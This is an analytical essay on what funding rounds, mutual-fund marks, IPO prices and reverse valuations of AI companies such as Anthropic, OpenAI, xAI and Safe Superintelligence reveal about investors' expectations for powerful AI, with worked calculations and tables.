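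Late-stage firms are the best comparison for investors in OpenAI and Anthropic, and almost all of them forecast. But they look only 3.9 years ahead on average, and just a third of their companies meet the projections. An investor with a four-year model has to cover everything after year four with one assumption about the company's value at that point. Most of these investors may therefore never have written down when they expect very powerful AI, which is the date a forecaster would hope to learn from them.

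When asked what mattered in setting a valuation, 86% of firms named the expected exit (a sale or listing) and 80% named the valuations of comparable companies. Both depend partly on what other investors will pay. If OpenAI's valuation rises because Anthropic's did, and Anthropic's next investors then use OpenAI as a comparison, the two valuations are not independent evidence about AI.

Over 90% of the venture capitalists said unicorns were slightly or significantly overvalued. Just under 40% had invested in a unicorn, and they were as likely as the rest to call unicorns overvalued. Gompers and colleagues call it a puzzle that investors keep buying. This may be partly because an investor with strong protections can think a headline valuation is too high and still consider its own shares a good buy. Investors may also think most unicorns are overvalued but the ones they chose are exceptions.

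### Prices that investors expect to lose on

Venture investors can also pay a price for a start-up's shares while believing that the company will probably fail. Suppose they believe that exactly one of 20 AI start-ups will become worth $400 billion and the others will become worthless, but they can't tell which will succeed. Each start-up is then worth $20 billion, ignoring the return investors need for waiting. An investor who buys 1% of each company at that price spends $4 billion, loses everything on 19 of them, and ends up with a $4 billion stake in the one that succeeds.

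If 20 AI companies are each valued at $20 billion, and one ends up worth $400 billion while the rest end up worthless, the total valuation was exactly right. But a forecaster who took each valuation as a prediction that the company would succeed would be wrong about 19 of them. Because a valuation averages over possible outcomes, the same valuation can fit very different beliefs about AI. A 50% chance of being worth $40 billion justifies a price of $20 billion, and so does a 1% chance of being worth $2 trillion.

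The survey's respondents also reported uneven outcomes, but far less extreme ones than in this example. They lost money on 24% of their past investments and made more than ten times their money on 9%.

Investors describe AI start-ups in the same terms. In *The AI boom is driving valuations sky-high almost overnight* (Garfinkle, 2025), Tom Biegala of Bison Ventures said that high valuations for new model developers reflect "an option value on those companies becoming the next OpenAI or Anthropic". He expected many of these developers not to grow into their valuations. Vinod Khosla, whose firm invested in OpenAI, wrote in The Information that most AI valuations were "bonkers", but that a few huge successes would more than pay for the losses.

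This reasoning applies best to small companies. A $10 billion start-up can grow a hundredfold and be worth about as much as Anthropic was in May 2026. Anthropic would have had to reach a value of $96.5 trillion to grow that much, so its May investors needed a much better chance of success to justify the price.

### Why fund valuations lag

Mutual funds have to report values for their private shares even when nobody is trading them, so their reports could in principle provide a second opinion between rounds. To test how useful these reports are, Agarwal, Barber and colleagues collected the values that 235 American funds reported for 334 private securities of 199 companies between 2010 and 2018 (*Private Company Valuations by Mutual Funds*). They matched each security to its exact funding round, so differences in share terms could not explain differences in value.

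Funds left the value unchanged in 46% of quarters, and changed it every 2.3 quarters on average. Most large changes followed new rounds, where the price rose by 47% on average. Only 6 of the 96 new rounds in the data had a lower price than the round before. In the quarter after a new round, funds valued about 60% of the older securities at exactly the new price, although the new shares often had better terms. A later paper by Agarwal, Barber and colleagues, *Do investors overvalue startups?*, estimates that funds reported values for their older, lower-ranking shares 43% above what the terms justified.

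Fund companies also disagreed about identical shares. The standard deviation of their reported values averaged 9.6% of the mean, which is about the spread when one company reports $19 and another $22. In a tenth of cases it exceeded 24.8%. Funds run by the same company differed by only 0.1%, probably because one committee set the value for all of them. If ten funds from one company report the same value for a share, they therefore provide only one opinion, which may be copied from the last round's price.

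The differences could come from funds manipulating their results or from some funds knowing more than others. In the published version, Agarwal, Barber and colleagues (2022) found evidence that some funds knew more, but not that funds manipulated their results. Fund companies with larger private holdings or better access to information changed their valuations more often between public announcements, and their valuations moved less closely with those of other fund companies. For a forecaster, the most useful report is a valuation change by one of these well-informed companies between rounds.

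In a 2020 study that Agarwal and colleagues cite, Imbierowicz and Rauch emphasise that the valuations of similar companies also influence how funds value unicorns. If a fund increases its valuation of one AI company because another has raised money at a high price, the higher valuation adds no information about either company.

By 2026, more funds had secondary prices to use. Smalera writes in an Augment newsletter that committees at funds open to ordinary investors use these prices, along with models, to set the funds' quarterly values. He argues that the prices come from a "closed loop" involving a handful of companies. If a fund's reported gains attract new money and it spends that money on more of the same scarce shares, it can push up the prices it will use to value its holdings next quarter.

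Mutual funds' unicorn holdings are still too small to explain the largest AI valuations this way. Morningstar's *Mutual Funds & Unicorns* puts them at $16.6 billion, or 0.3% of the assets of actively managed American stock funds in June 2024. Anthropic raised almost four times as much in its May 2026 round.

### Cognition's seven weeks

Cognition, which makes the AI coding agent Devin, announced on 8 September 2026 that it had raised more than $2 billion at a $48 billion valuation. *Cognition weighs new funding round at a $70bn to $80bn valuation* (Dina, 2026) cites a Business Insider report that by late October the company had offers valuing it at $70 billion to $80 billion. Those offers were 46% to 67% above the valuation announced seven weeks earlier.

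Revenue growth could explain about half to three quarters of the increase. Between May and September, Cognition's run-rate revenue grew from $492 million to almost $900 million, while its valuation doubled in 15 weeks. The valuation was about 50 times revenue both before and after. If revenue had kept growing at that pace, it would have risen by another third in the next seven weeks. At September's multiple, the company would then have been worth about $64 billion.

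The remaining $6 billion to $16 billion could come from a change in who was bidding. In the example of the company that chose its investors, moving from its preferred price of $700 billion to the clearing price of $920 billion would raise the valuation by 31% without any investor changing its opinion. Investors whom Cognition turned away in September may likewise have been willing all along to invest at a valuation above $48 billion.

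SpaceX's $60 billion takeover of Cursor, one of Cognition's main rivals, is a less likely cause. It gave investors a high price to compare Cognition with, but SpaceX had made the deal official in June, so investors in September already knew about it.

Offers are also weaker evidence than a completed round. Cognition's talks were at an early stage, and bidders who quote a high valuation can still ask for stronger protections or withdraw. If Cognition sells shares at $80 billion, readers can use the revenue it reports at the time to judge how much of the increase in valuation came from sales growth.

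## Testing private prices against later market prices

When a company lists on a stock exchange, investors who couldn't get into its private rounds can buy its shares, and sceptics can sell them short. The market price therefore provides a check on the price of the last round. The comparison has to use share prices, because headline valuations also change with the number of shares.

Suppose the example company, which sold shares at $10 for a headline valuation of $1 billion, splits each share into ten. It then issues shares to staff and new investors until there are 1.5 billion shares, and lists at $0.80 a share. Its market value is $1.2 billion, 20% above the old headline. But an investor who paid $10 for one share now has ten shares worth $8 in total, a loss of 20%.

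If splits turn one old share into s new ones, the change in price is

change = (s × listing price ÷ round price) − 1.

Comparing a private price with a later market price measures how opinions of the company changed, but an investor's return can differ from that change. Square went public at a price 42% below that of its last private round, but a ratchet clause gave the investors in that round enough extra shares to make a 20% profit.

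### Anthropic's share price

New investors in Anthropic's May 2026 round paid $589.01 a share. The cheaper shares in that round came from old loans. Anthropic split its Class A and Class N shares ten for one on 17 September, according to a company statement relayed in 东方财富网's *Anthropic：于9月17日对授权、发行及流通的A类股票和N类股票实施了10比1的股票拆分* (2026). The May price equals $58.90 a share after the split.

Anthropic first offered 825 million shares at $70 to $78 each. On 18 November, Anthropic (2026) announced that it was selling 980 million at $83, so it had found buyers for 19% more shares at a price above its original range. In OpenAI's autumn round, by contrast, both the price and the size of the round had fallen.

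EconoTimes' *Anthropic Shares Close 17% Above IPO Price After Early Retreat* (2026) gives the first day's opening and closing prices. Later prices come from AiSeek's *Anthropic closes at $106.45, its highest price since its Nasdaq listing* (2026), 每日经济新闻's *Anthropic股价盘中创上市新高后迅速转跌 跌幅扩大至5.5%* (2026) and Moadel's *Anthropic Has Jumped 20% Since Its First Close in November* (2026).

| Date in 2026 | Price | Amount | Change from May round |
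|---|---|---|---|
| 28 May | Series H, adjusted for the split | $58.90 | |
| 18 November | IPO | $83.00 | +41% |
| 19 November | First trade | $111.50 | +89% |
| 19 November | First close | $97.17 | +65% |
| 23–27 November | Lowest trade | $73.85 | +25% |
| 30 November | Close | $106.45 | +81% |
| 4 December | Highest trade | $124.17 | +111% |
| 7 December | Close | $115.68 | +96% |

Even the lowest of these prices is 25% above what investors paid in May. A rising stock market can't explain the gain, because the main American indexes were lower on the day Anthropic listed than at the time of the May round. *Anthropic shares close 17% above IPO price* (Stan, 2026) reports that they were at seven-month lows that day, and *Wall Street ends sharply lower* (The Straits Times, 2026) reports that the S&P 500 had fallen for five sessions in a row.

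### One share price, several company values

Anthropic's reported total value varied far more than its share price because outlets used different share counts. The 10 November filing listed 13.09 billion shares outstanding after the IPO. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic's IPO Filing Sets a $70 to $78 Price Range* (2026) added options and stock awards to reach 15.93 billion. At $70 to $78 a share, the smaller count gives a value of $916 billion to $1.02 trillion, and the larger count gives $1.12 trillion to $1.24 trillion.

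Some outlets reported still higher values at the same prices. ABC News' *Anthropic seeks $70 to $78 a share in new IPO filing* (2026) gave about $1.3 trillion, and Parekh (2026), in *AI*, gave $1.26 trillion to $1.4 trillion. Parekh's range implies about 18 billion shares, close to the widest count in the final prospectus. Cape Fear Advisors (2026), in *Anthropic, Adding it Up*, calculated that count by including every share that Anthropic had promised or might have to issue.

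| Share count in the final prospectus | Value at $83 | At $97.17 | At $115.68 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12.37B outstanding under accounting rules | $1.03T | $1.20T | $1.43T |
| 13.22B legally outstanding | $1.10T | $1.28T | $1.53T |
| 18.14B including promised shares | $1.51T | $1.76T | $2.10T |

The two smaller counts differ by 847 million shares that Anthropic gave to its Public Benefit Fund. An Anthropic subsidiary holds these shares, so accountants don't treat them as outstanding. The largest count adds options, unvested stock awards, shares promised to match staff donations, and about 1.5 billion shares that Amazon can still get by converting its notes. It counts options net, assuming Anthropic uses the money staff pay to exercise them to buy back other shares.

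At the first trade price of $111.50, the largest share count gives Anthropic a value of $2.02 trillion. A report that the company was worth over $2 trillion could therefore be as accurate as one that put it at $1.1 trillion the night before. The underwriters (the banks that sold the shares) then used their option to buy another 147 million shares, which raised the legal count to 13.37 billion.

Data services can count even fewer shares. Moadel puts Anthropic's market value in December near $905 billion, which implies a count of fewer than 8 billion shares that probably leaves out some classes. On the first day of trading, Google Finance's *Anthropic PBC (ANT) Stock Price & News* listed 7.58 billion shares outstanding but a market value of $1.27 trillion, which corresponds to 13.2 billion shares at $96 each.

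Anthropic's share price had almost doubled, but comparing $905 billion with May's $965 billion would suggest that the company had lost 6% of its value. Between May and the IPO, the share price rose 41%, but comparing May's headline value with the IPO value gives a rise of 14% on the legal share count and 56% on the widest one. The widest count is the closest to the one used for May's headline value, about 16.4 billion shares after the split, but it still overstates the rise because the number of shares had grown by 11%.

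### The suppliers' $26 billion

Seven suppliers and partners bought $26.0 billion of Class N shares from Anthropic at the IPO price. Google and Nvidia each invested $10 billion; AMD invested $2.5 billion; Broadcom, Micron and Microsoft each invested $1 billion; and a subsidiary of the chipmaker TSMC invested $500 million.

These purchases are weak evidence that $83 was a sensible price. Each company had committed a sum in dollars and accepted whatever price the IPO set. According to Cape Fear Advisors, the companies got 38 million fewer shares at $83 than they would have at $74, the middle of the original range. AMD's purchase also met part of a commitment from a July hardware supply agreement.

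Some of the buyers have contracts worth far more than their investments. Broadcom paid $1 billion for Anthropic shares and is due about $125.2 billion in rent from Anthropic over five years. If its profit margin on that rent were 40%, the profit on 2% of the contract would repay the investment.

The public offering is much better evidence. Anthropic (2026) reports that investors in the offering paid $93.5 billion for 1.127 billion shares, 78% of the total raised in the offering and the private placement together. Most of them had nothing to sell to Anthropic. In May, investors made new commitments of about $44.5 billion at the full price.

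Amazon took no part in the placement. The final prospectus helps to explain the cheap shares in the May round. According to the prospectus, Amazon's notes convert at about $3.37 a share, or $33.70 before the split. That matches the average price of the two cheap classes, so those shares very probably came from Amazon's notes.

### SpaceX and xAI

SpaceX went public five months before Anthropic. According to AllMind, it raised $75 billion, or $86.25 billion with the underwriters' option, at a valuation of $1.765 trillion. It had bought xAI, the developer of the Grok models, in February 2026, so its shareholders owned part of an AI laboratory as well as the rocket and Starlink satellite internet businesses.

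Elon Musk controlled both companies before the merger, and he had already merged xAI with another of his companies, the social network X. Two of xAI's main valuations therefore came from deals in which he controlled both sides.

| Date | Event | xAI's valuation | Other party |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2024 | Raised $6B | $24B | Outside investors |
| December 2024 | Raised $6B | About $50B | Outside investors |
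| March 2025 | Merged with X | $80B | A company Musk controlled |
| January 2026 | Raised $20B | About $230B | Outside investors, including Nvidia |
| February 2026 | Joined SpaceX | $250B | A company Musk controlled |

xAI's valuation grew tenfold in under two years, but at least $59 billion of the increase came from additions to the company. The merger with X added $33 billion after debts, and the two later rounds in the table brought in $26 billion of cash.

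The $250 billion merger price is weaker evidence than a round price, partly because Musk was on both sides and partly because SpaceX paid in its own shares. SpaceX valued itself at $1 trillion, so xAI's owners got 20% of a company supposedly worth $1.25 trillion. They would have got the same 20% if SpaceX had been valued at $500 billion and xAI at $125 billion. In a merger paid for in shares, only the ratio between the two valuations affects who owns what, so the companies can raise both figures proportionally without changing either side's stake.

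The ratio did matter to investors who owned shares in only one of the companies. It was also roughly in line with outside prices, since xAI's investors had accepted a valuation of about $230 billion a month earlier.

SpaceX's listing can't show whether xAI was worth $250 billion. If the $1.765 trillion listing valuation includes the $75 billion of new money, the existing business was worth $1.69 trillion, about 35% more than at the merger. If rockets and satellites were still worth $1 trillion, xAI was worth $690 billion. If xAI still made up a fifth of the company, it was worth $338 billion. If rockets and satellites were worth the full $1.69 trillion, xAI was worth nothing. The share price fits all three cases equally well because it values only the company as a whole.

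An analyst could estimate xAI's value by valuing the rocket and satellite businesses separately and subtracting them from SpaceX's market value, but a 15% error in a $1.4 trillion estimate for those businesses would be $210 billion, most of xAI's merger price. SpaceX's market value also fell by that amount, or nearly 13%, on the morning of 5 August, according to a headline from National Business Daily (每日经济新闻).

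Even with a reliable value for the AI business, it would be hard to tell what investors expect of xAI's own models. *Anthropic's S-1*, from Augment, reports that SpaceX's filing disclosed a contract to supply Anthropic with compute for $1.25 billion a month. Investors might therefore value xAI highly because they expect Anthropic to need its data centres, even if they think Grok will fail.

### Companies that did worse

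Many companies outside AI have listed far below a private price. The grocery delivery company Instacart sold shares privately at $125 in March 2021, for a headline valuation of $39 billion, and listed at $30 in September 2023. The headline valuation stayed at $39 billion until the listing, although Instacart cut its internal valuation to about $24 billion in March 2022.

Some investors negotiate ratchets or vetoes over a listing at a low price, so they clearly take that risk seriously. But these terms don't show how often such listings happen.

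Later private rounds hide many falls in value, because a struggling company can delay raising money or offer investors better terms to keep its price up.

Studies that count listings below the last private price can also miss large losses, because some companies' valuations fall before they list. The Swedish payments company Klarna had a headline valuation of $45.6 billion in 2021 and $6.7 billion in 2022, then listed at about $15 billion in 2025. Klarna would count as a success in such a study, even though it listed at about a third of its peak valuation.

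Many AI companies never reached a listing:

| Company | Headline valuation | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Argo AI (self-driving cars) | Over $7B in 2019 | Closed in 2022; Ford wrote off $2.7B |
| Zoox (self-driving cars) | $3.2B in 2018 | Amazon bought it for about $1.2B in 2020 |
| Olive (hospital administration) | $4B in 2021 | Sold its businesses and closed in 2023 |
| Inflection (chatbots) | $4B in 2023 | Microsoft hired most of the staff in 2024 and paid about $650M, mainly for a licence |
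| Builder.ai (app development) | Over $1B in 2023 | Became insolvent in 2025 |

Investors can recover their money even when a company sells for far less than its headline valuation. Zoox sold for $1.2 billion, less than 40% of its headline valuation, but it had raised about $1 billion, so the sale price was enough to repay every investor with an ordinary liquidation preference. Common shareholders would have taken most of the loss.

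The five headline valuations total about $19 billion. Anthropic's existing shares gained roughly $400 billion between the May round and the IPO. Counting companies suggests that five of these six headline valuations were too high, while adding up the valuations suggests that investors were too cautious. Neither result can be generalized to all AI companies, because these are well-known cases and not a random sample.

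The first approach suits someone asking whether a typical AI start-up is worth its headline valuation. The second comes closer to testing whether investors as a group expected too much from AI, but its result depends almost entirely on two or three companies.

### What a higher listing price proves

Anthropic's listing shows that not every private AI valuation is too high, but it is much weaker evidence that the May price was a good forecast.

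Companies that list are not a random sample. Suppose investors value ten AI start-ups at $1 billion each. Four become worth $1.9 billion each and the other six $400 million each, which makes $10 billion in total, so the investors were right on average. If only the four successful companies list, a study of listings will find that prices rose 90%, while a study of start-ups that closed or sold cheaply will find that they fell 60%.

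Investors also learned a lot between May and November. If they required a 15% annual return, a fair price of $58.90 in May would have grown to about $63 by the IPO without any news. The other $20 of the increase could have come from good news, a May price that was too low, or an IPO price that was too high.

Bercea's *Anthropic IPO* puts Anthropic's run-rate revenue at $47 billion in May and about $81 billion at the end of October, an increase of 72%. Its valuation was 20.5 times revenue in May and, on the widest share count, 18.6 times at the IPO price, so investors were paying slightly less for each dollar of revenue.

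The May price already reflected some of that growth. Suppose investors had expected revenue of $65 billion by October. Actual revenue would then have been 25% higher than expected, and a matching rise on top of the normal return would take the share price to about $78. Most of the gain would then reflect the business growing faster than investors had forecast, so the May price would have been a poor forecast that was too low. Anthropic also had more willing buyers than it needed and may not have charged them the highest price it could, which could also have made the May price low.

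A company's value can also rise by chance after a funding round, so a higher IPO price doesn't prove that the round's price was right. Suppose the IPO price was right, and Anthropic's May price was either exactly right or 30% above the company's true value. With share prices this volatile, a 41% rise to $83 in six months is possible in either case. At the 90% annual volatility that Gornall and Strebulaev assumed for start-ups, the rise is about 1.6 times as likely if the May price was right, so a forecaster who began with even odds should raise the chance that it was right to 61%. At 50% volatility, the rise is about three times as likely if the May price was right, and the forecaster should raise the chance to 76%.

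That calculation assumes the IPO price was correct, but Anthropic and its banks set that price and chose the buyers, much as in a private round. The first day's trading was more open. Google Finance showed that 312 million shares, more than a quarter of the number sold in the IPO, had changed hands by 12:17, less than half an hour after the first trade.

Most existing shareholders still couldn't sell, because they had agreed to lock-ups, which bar sales for a set period after a listing. According to Bercea, current and former staff could sell up to 315 million shares on the first day. Together with the IPO shares, those made up about 11% of the 13.37 billion shares outstanding. Short sellers could bet against the stock, but shareholders who thought $97 was too high mostly had to wait to sell.

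The lock-ups end in stages. Up to 303 million more shares become available on 15 December and again on 5 January, up to 1.7 billion after Anthropic reports its annual results, and up to 3 billion by 17 May 2027. Prices after those dates will reflect the views of many more holders, so they will be a better test of the May round than the first close, though they will also reflect another six months of news about Anthropic.

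OpenAI may provide the next test, since Stan reports that it plans to list in 2027. A forecaster can prepare by recording the share prices from its 2026 rounds and what its investors expect it to earn by the time it lists. If OpenAI lists at a higher price, comparing its actual earnings with those expectations will help show whether its investors judged the company well or the business surprised them.

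## Working out what a valuation implies about AI

If investors really thought Anthropic was worth $965 billion in May 2026, they must have expected it to earn a lot of money eventually. A reverse valuation works out how much by solving for the revenue that would justify the price, instead of calculating a price from a revenue forecast as an ordinary valuation does. Peterson did this for OpenAI's March 2026 round and Anthropic's May round.

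### Solving for future revenue

Peterson sets the price equal to today's value of all the cash the company will ever generate:

P = Σ [R_t × m_t ÷ (1 + r)^t] + R₁₀ × m₁₀ × (1 + g) ÷ [(r − g) × (1 + r)^10]

The sum covers years 1 to 10, and the last term covers everything after that. The symbols mean:

- **P:** the headline valuation.
- **R_t:** revenue in year t. It starts from the run-rate revenue at the time of the round ($24 billion for OpenAI, $47 billion for Anthropic) and grows at a constant rate to R₁₀, the unknown.
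- **m_t:** the cash margin, or the fraction of revenue left after operating costs, taxes and investment. It rises in a straight line from −10% to a mature level in year ten.
- **r:** the discount rate, which is the annual return investors require.
- **g:** the growth rate after year ten, which Peterson sets at 2%.

In Peterson's main case, r is 15% and the mature margin is 25%. Anthropic would then need $1,469 billion of revenue in year ten, about twice what Amazon sold in 2025. A quarter of that, $367 billion, would be free cash. The last term of the formula converts this to a value of $2,881 billion at the end of year ten, which is worth $712 billion today. Cash from the first ten years accounts for the other $253 billion of the valuation.

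About 74% of Anthropic's valuation therefore comes from cash it would generate after year ten, compared with 75% for OpenAI. By the same formula, Anthropic's first five years contribute about $9 billion, or less than 1% of the valuation. Investors could be badly wrong about Anthropic's profits up to 2031 and still have paid a fair price.

The required revenue depends heavily on the assumptions:

| Assumptions | OpenAI's year-ten revenue | Anthropic's year-ten revenue |
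|---|---|---|
| Main case: 15% discount rate, 25% margin | $1,321B | $1,469B |
| 40% margin | $797B | $879B |
| 10% discount rate | $571B | $638B |
| 10% discount rate and 40% margin | $347B | $386B |
| Price reduced by a quarter | $982B | $1,090B |
| Value after year ten halved | $2,168B | $2,389B |

Anthropic would have to grow 41% a year for ten years to reach the main-case figure, or 23% a year in the easiest case. For OpenAI, the rates are 49% and 31%.

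The row with the reduced price takes a quarter off Anthropic's valuation to correct for share terms and suppliers' motives, which lowers the required revenue by 26%. Changing the discount rate from 15% to 10% lowers it by 57%, and nobody outside the investment firms knows which rate the buyers used.

The discount rate can also conceal an investor's estimate of the risk of failure. Discounting at 15% gives the same result as discounting at 10% and assuming a 4.3% chance each year that the company becomes worthless, which compounds to 36% over ten years. An investor who used 15% for Anthropic may have been demanding a high return, or may have wanted a normal return and allowed for that risk of failure.

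OpenAI's losses could make its target harder to reach. In Peterson's main case, OpenAI generates a small amount of cash over its first five years, but the Financial Times reported in September 2026 that OpenAI had projected a deficit of $278 billion for 2026 to 2030. Putting that deficit into the formula raises the required revenue from $1,321 billion to $1,632 billion.

Rolfes (2026), an analyst at the data company PitchBook, made a similar calculation in *Anthropic: The S-1 Expected to Price AI* and found that Anthropic would need much less revenue, but much sooner. With a 12% discount rate and 3% long-run growth, Anthropic would need $120 billion to $135 billion of free cash in 2030 to justify its $965 billion valuation. At cash margins of 30% to 35%, that means revenue of $345 billion to $450 billion. Anthropic would have to grow by 62% to 73% a year until then, and after that only as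 fast as the wider economy.

Anthropic is well ahead of Peterson's path so far. Its run-rate revenue had reached about $81 billion by the end of October 2026, which the main case doesn't reach until around the end of 2027. Reuters reported in August that the company was forecasting revenue of $190 billion to $200 billion for 2028, about twice what the path requires for that year. But the path also requires 41% growth every year until 2036, which is harder than growing quickly for two years.

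The calculation shows only which combinations of revenue, margin and discount rate are consistent with the price. Peterson warns that it can't establish what investors expected.

### Revenue multiples

As a shortcut, many readers instead divide the valuation by current revenue and treat a high multiple as a sign of high expectations. The figures below come from Peterson and Rolfes. Peterson's revenue figures for Anthropic in September and May are lower bounds, so the true multiples may be slightly lower.

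| Company | Valuation | Run-rate revenue | Multiple |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, September 2025 | $183B | $5B | 37 |
| Anthropic, February 2026 | $380B | $14B | 27 |
| Anthropic, May 2026 | $965B | $47B | 21 |
| OpenAI, March 2026 | $852B | $24B | 36 |
| Databricks, 2026 | $134B | $5.4B | 25 |
| xAI, at its merger with SpaceX | $250B | $3.2B | 78 |

Anthropic's multiple fell by almost half in under nine months, more likely because revenue expected in later years arrived early than because investors lost faith in powerful AI. Investors were paying ever higher prices at the time, but a forecaster who used multiples to measure their belief would conclude that it had fallen. Databricks, which sells software for storing and analysing data, had a higher multiple than Anthropic in mid-2026, though hardly anyone expects it to build superintelligence.

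Companies also count revenue differently. Anthropic includes everything customers pay for its models through cloud marketplaces, although the cloud companies keep some of the money. Rolfes estimates that without those payments, and without sales to Google and Amazon, Anthropic's revenue in May might have been $25 billion to $35 billion, which would put the multiple at 28 to 39. That adjustment looks too large to correct for marketplace fees alone, which came to about 7.6% of Anthropic's revenue in 2025. Removing the same percentage in May would raise the multiple only from about 20.5 to 22.

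### Different futures at the same price

Even a forecaster who knew that Anthropic's investors required a 15% return could not tell what kind of AI they expected. Economists call this an identification problem. Several explanations fit the same observation, so it can't show which is right. Two futures based on Peterson's figures illustrate the problem.

In the first, AI becomes extremely capable, and by 2036 customers spend $10 trillion a year on AI software and services, about a third of what the American economy produced in 2025. Several companies sell models of similar quality, so competition keeps prices low. Anthropic gets 14.7% of the spending, or $1,469 billion, and keeps 25% of that as cash. The company is worth $965 billion today.

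In the second, AI is useful but much less capable, and customers spend $2 trillion. Anthropic dominates the market with 44% of sales, or $879 billion, and keeps 40% of that as cash. It is again worth $965 billion today, although the AI market is only a fifth as large as in the first.

A small chance of an enormous success would also produce the same price. If investors saw a 95% chance that Anthropic was a good software company worth $500 billion and a 5% chance that it was an enormous success worth $9.8 trillion, they would value it at $965 billion. About half of that value would come from each possibility.

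Looking at several companies together rules out some of these futures. Peterson compares the combined revenue that OpenAI and Anthropic need with the total that customers might spend. In the main case, they need $2.79 trillion, which is 140% of a $2 trillion market and 56% of a $5 trillion one. So investors who used the main-case assumptions for both companies can't have expected a $2 trillion market. But the result depends on those assumptions. With a 10% discount rate and 40% margins, the two companies need only 37% of a $2 trillion market.

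What the valuations imply also depends on whether investors expected both companies to succeed. If they expected one to succeed and the other to become worthless, the winner would have to be worth about $1.8 trillion to justify both prices. A forecaster who included both companies' revenue in the size of the future market would then be combining outcomes that investors never expected to happen together.

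### Safe Superintelligence

The valuation of a company with no sales seems easier to interpret, since it can't reflect an existing business. OpenAI's former chief scientist Ilya Sutskever co-founded Safe Superintelligence (SSI) in 2024. In the announcement of an investment by NVIDIA (2026), SSI says it has "one goal and one product: a safe superintelligence".

SSI raised $2 billion in April 2025 at a $32 billion valuation, according to CTech's *Ilya Sutskever’s Safe Superintelligence raises $2B at $32B valuation*. The investment firm Greenoaks led the round and reportedly put in $500 million.

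The simplest reading assumes that SSI either succeeds or ends up worthless. If success would make it worth $10 trillion, then a $32 billion valuation implies a 0.32% chance of success (32 ÷ 10,000). This estimate is too low because it doesn't account for the many more shares SSI will probably sell before it succeeds, or for the return its investors want for waiting.

If later rounds halve their stake, the implied chance doubles to 0.64%. If investors also require 15% a year for eight years, each dollar they put in has to become $3.06 on average, which raises the chance to about 2%. The value of success matters just as much:

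| Value of SSI if it succeeds | Implied chance, simple division | With dilution and a 15% return |
|---|---|---|
| $1 trillion | 3.2% | 20% |
| $10 trillion | 0.32% | 2.0% |
| $100 trillion | 0.032% | 0.20% |

The middle column shows what a reader would get by dividing the headline valuation by a guess. The last column is better, but it still assumes that SSI will either build superintelligence or fail completely.

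SSI could also become an ordinary AI company. With the same dilution and required return, investors need it to be worth $196 billion on average after eight years. A one-in-five chance that it becomes worth $980 billion, roughly Anthropic's valuation in May 2026, is enough to justify the whole price, so an investor could have paid it without believing in superintelligence.

Investors might not lose everything if SSI fails, either. Globes' *SSI could be set to unveil revolutionary language model* (2026) links to an earlier report that SSI had turned down a takeover offer from Meta, so its researchers evidently have some value to other companies. If SSI's investors have an ordinary liquidation preference, and half of the possible failures would end in a sale that repaid them after four years, the 2% falls to 1.4%. The preference barely mattered for Anthropic, but it matters more for SSI because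 SSI is small enough for many companies to buy.

The $32 billion figure is also old. SiliconANGLE's *Ilya Sutskever’s Safe Superintelligence gets access to Nvidia's Vera Rubin platform* (2026) reported a new investment by Nvidia in July 2026 but still gave $32 billion as SSI's valuation, using PitchBook's data. The announcement didn't give an amount or a price. Verdict reports that Bloomberg put the deal at $5 billion. That would have bought Nvidia 13.5% of SSI at a pre-money valuation of $32 billion, or 4.8% at $100 billion. Until one of the companies discloses the price, the 2% reflects opinions from April 2025.

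Nvidia invested in SSI after getting what the announcement calls "rare access" to its closely guarded research, so it probably knew more about SSI's progress than most other investors do. But Nvidia also wants to sell chips, and Globes expects it to get the money back through SSI's purchases. Alphabet may have had a similar motive in 2025. Reuters' *Alphabet, Nvidia invest in OpenAI co-founder Sutskever's SSI, source says* describes how Alphabet invested in SSI in the same week that its cloud business announced a deal to sell SSI its chips.

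Globes reported that by August 2026 some of SSI's investors were thought to be pressing Sutskever for progress towards launching a product, which would be odd if they had paid only for a chance of superintelligence.

### Separating superintelligence from ordinary business

*Finance and AI Timelines*, a forum post responding to the scenario *AI 2027*, uses SSI to interpret the valuations of other companies. It compares OpenAI at $260 billion, Anthropic at $61.5 billion and SSI at $32 billion. It suggests that the valuations differed because investors gave all three a similar chance of building superintelligence but thought OpenAI far more likely to become the next Alphabet or Meta. The post concludes that Wall Street expected AI to be about as transformative as the search engine.

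Suppose a chance at superintelligence is worth the same amount, S, at all three companies. SSI has no other business, so S can be at most $32 billion. OpenAI's $260 billion was its pre-money valuation, so $300 billion is the right figure to compare with the other two. Hopes for superintelligence would then make up at most about a tenth of OpenAI's valuation and about half of Anthropic's.

Later prices support part of this. Anthropic's run-rate revenue grew from $1 billion in late 2024 to $47 billion in May 2026, and its headline valuation overtook OpenAI's. If S had stayed at $32 billion, it would have made up 3% of Anthropic's price by then. Ordinary sales growth seems to account for most of the change in the two companies' relative valuations.

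But the subtraction assumes the three companies had an equal chance, which is hard to defend. SSI had raised a few billion dollars, while OpenAI had just announced a $40 billion round and had far more money to spend on computing. If investors thought OpenAI's chance was five times SSI's, the superintelligence part of OpenAI's price could have been $160 billion, or more than half. We can't work out both each company's chance and the value of the rest of its business from the three prices alone.

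The post also treats building products and building superintelligence as competing activities. It calls a superhuman AI researcher unprofitable, and predicts that investors will slow the laboratories down by pushing them towards products. But coding tools have turned out to serve both purposes, since they became one of Anthropic's main sources of revenue and the company also uses its models to write much of its own code. When the same skill earns money now and speeds up research, an investor who becomes more optimistic about one effect will usually become more optimistic about the other, so subtraction can't separate them.

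The post's doubts about *AI 2027* also look weaker in hindsight. The post quotes the scenario as projecting that within a year OpenAI would be valued at $1 trillion on revenue of $26 billion, and calls the scenario's financial projections "somewhat unrealistic". About a year later, OpenAI was valued at $852 billion and had annualized revenue of $24 billion. The projections were close, but that doesn't show that investors shared the scenario's view of superintelligence.

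The post also claims that Nvidia, then worth $2.5 trillion, would be worthless in a world with AGI, because AI could design the chips itself. If so, a high Nvidia price is evidence against AGI. But shares can be valuable for what a company earns before it becomes obsolete. At a 10% discount rate, $470 billion a year for eight years is worth $2.5 trillion, even if Nvidia earns nothing afterwards. The post still has a point, because Nvidia's profits at the time were less than a fifth of that, so investors were expecting either very fast growth or a long future. They may also have thought that Nvidia's software and its access to scarce manufacturing capacity would keep it profitable after AI had learned to design chips.

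One reply to the post points out that Google had reached the front of the AI race with Gemini 2.5. Google pays for its AI research from advertising profits, so it doesn't need investors who believe in superintelligence, and there is no funding round from which to estimate its chance of building superintelligence.

### When success doesn't reach shareholders

The calculations so far assume that shareholders would own whatever value a successful company created. They might not, for several reasons, each of which makes a share price understate how likely investors think transformative AI is.

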